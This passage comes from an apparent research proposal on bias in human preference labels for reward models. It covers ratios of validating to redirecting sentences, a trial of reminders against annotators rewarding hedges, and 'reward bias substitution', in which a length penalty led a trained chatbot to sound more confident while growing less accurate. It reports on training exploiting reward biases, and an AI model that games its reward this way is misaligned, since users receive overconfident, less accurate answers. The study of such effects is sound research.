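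The second part examines trained models from outside. The researcher collects 50 prompts in each of four categories: trauma, loneliness, neutral requests, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. One of the proposed measures compares sentences that validate the user's feelings (V) with sentences that redirect the user towards advice or help (R):

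$$\text{ratio} = \frac{V+1}{R+1}$$

A reply with three validating sentences and no redirecting ones scores 4, and one with two of each scores 1. The hypothesis predicts high scores on distressing prompts but not on neutral ones. It also predicts fewer hedges in replies to distressing prompts, so strain could affect the behaviour the trial is about.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to try the measures on three versions of one open model, saved at successive stages of training. They acknowledge that this would test only the measures, because a company could also have designed its model to be warm. To show that strain causes the pattern, researchers would need records from annotators or a controlled experiment, which would require ethical review.

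In the hedging trial, random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair as long as the groups work under the same conditions. Session times and recent topics are still worth recording, because if the effect of the reminder fades, they could help show whether annotators forgot it or were tired.

### Following the labels into a model

The next step is to train several reward models on each group's labels, using the same pairs and the same number of labels for each model. Training each one on a different random selection of the group's annotators would show how much the results vary. With only one model per group, a difference between the groups might come from a handful of unusual annotators.

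The reward models should then score direct and hedged answers to new questions. After Fein and colleagues removed the component associated with hedging, every model scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher on the others. A successful intervention on annotators should produce the same pattern.

The strength of a correction matters. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured how well each reward model's preferred label correlated with correctness. Removing the whole component linked to stated confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing half the component left the second model's correlation at 0.35. If annotators respond similarly, an emphatic reminder could do worse than a mild one,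 so a larger trial might compare two strengths of reminder.

A good benchmark score for a reward model does not guarantee that a language model trained with it will be good. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. The reward models' benchmark accuracy correlated with the results of optimising against them at 0.75 when a model drafted several replies and kept the best-scoring one, and at 0.61 after reinforcement learning. The benchmark is therefore useful for screening, but the trial should go on to train a language model and test it.

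### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for when a developer removes one bias from the reward and training exploits another instead. They trained a small Llama chatbot with a published reward model and subtracted points for long replies, testing three penalties with four training runs each. The table gives the average results.

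| | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length (tokens, or pieces of words) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

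The penalty shortened replies as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on open questions. A developer who checked only reply length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this harm. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy almost unchanged from the starting model, so the penalty caused the deterioration. There was no significant change in how often the model gave way when a user questioned its answer.

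Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalising length discourages hedging, which makes replies sound more confident. The rise in confidence fits this explanation, but the fall in accuracy was much larger and may have another cause, such as a penalty strong enough to damage the answers directly. Results also varied a good deal between runs, and with the strongest penalty the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy was 29% to 52%.

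Their mathematical argument shows why a fixed set of test replies can miss such side effects. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of a reply's length, its confidence and its real quality, each measured in standard deviations. In a simple version of the proof, removing length from the reward changes the trained model's average confidence and quality by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\lambda}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\lambda}$$

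Here $\rho_{LC}$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's replies, and $\rho_{LQ}$ is the correlation between length and quality. If longer replies tend to sound less sure, with a correlation of −0.5, and λ is 1, confidence rises by half a standard deviation. Quality falls by the same amount if longer replies also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, but rises if that correlation is −0.5. A fixed test set always contains the same replies, so a successful correction and a harmful one get the same score.

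Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward directly, so we can only infer that retrained annotators could cause the same problem. The inference is plausible because hedged replies may also be longer, vaguer or closer to refusals. If practice teaches annotators to reward hedges, the trained model could pick up any of these features too.

They recommend measuring at least the length, confidence and agreement with users in the trained model's own replies, and repeating the test with two different starting models. The hedging trial should also measure refusals, vague answers and factual accuracy. Whoever assesses the final replies should not have seen the reminder, or they may reward the habit it encouraged. An easier first check is to measure the same features in the best-scoring of several drafts from the starting model.

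The researcher should also report how widely each reward model's scores vary, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving λ. If practice makes annotators agree more often, reward gaps widen and training moves the model further from its starting point. This could change its behaviour even on questions unrelated to hedges.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing such biases from preference learning and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. A trial that followed the effects of annotators' labels far enough to rule it out would therefore be stricter than current practice for changes to the reward itself.

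### How the earlier experiments compare

The table rates eight earlier experiments on five features of the proposed trial. The driving game gets a "partly" for one feature because annotators chose between two clips and had no label to overuse, but could still have raised their scores with a shortcut, such as always choosing the clip that reached the goal.

| Experiment | People | Known right answers | Separates discrimination from a criterion shift | Delayed test | New task | Labels followed into a model |
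|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues: dialect priming | 334 in three groups | No | No | No | No | No |
| Röttger and colleagues: written guidelines | 60 in three groups | No | No | No | No | No |
| Clark and colleagues: practice at spotting machine text | 1,170 in three trained groups | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Milička and colleagues: feedback on machine text | 254 in two groups | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
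| Sellier and colleagues: debiasing game | 290 in two groups | Yes, for one case | No | Yes, up to seven weeks | Yes | No |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues: training in a preference rule | 10 per group | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, a similar game | Yes |
| Dandekar and colleagues: priming about a driver's skill | 46 per group | No | No | No | No | Only in simulations |
| Epping and colleagues: feedback and probabilities for cell images | 290 in four groups | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, image classifiers |
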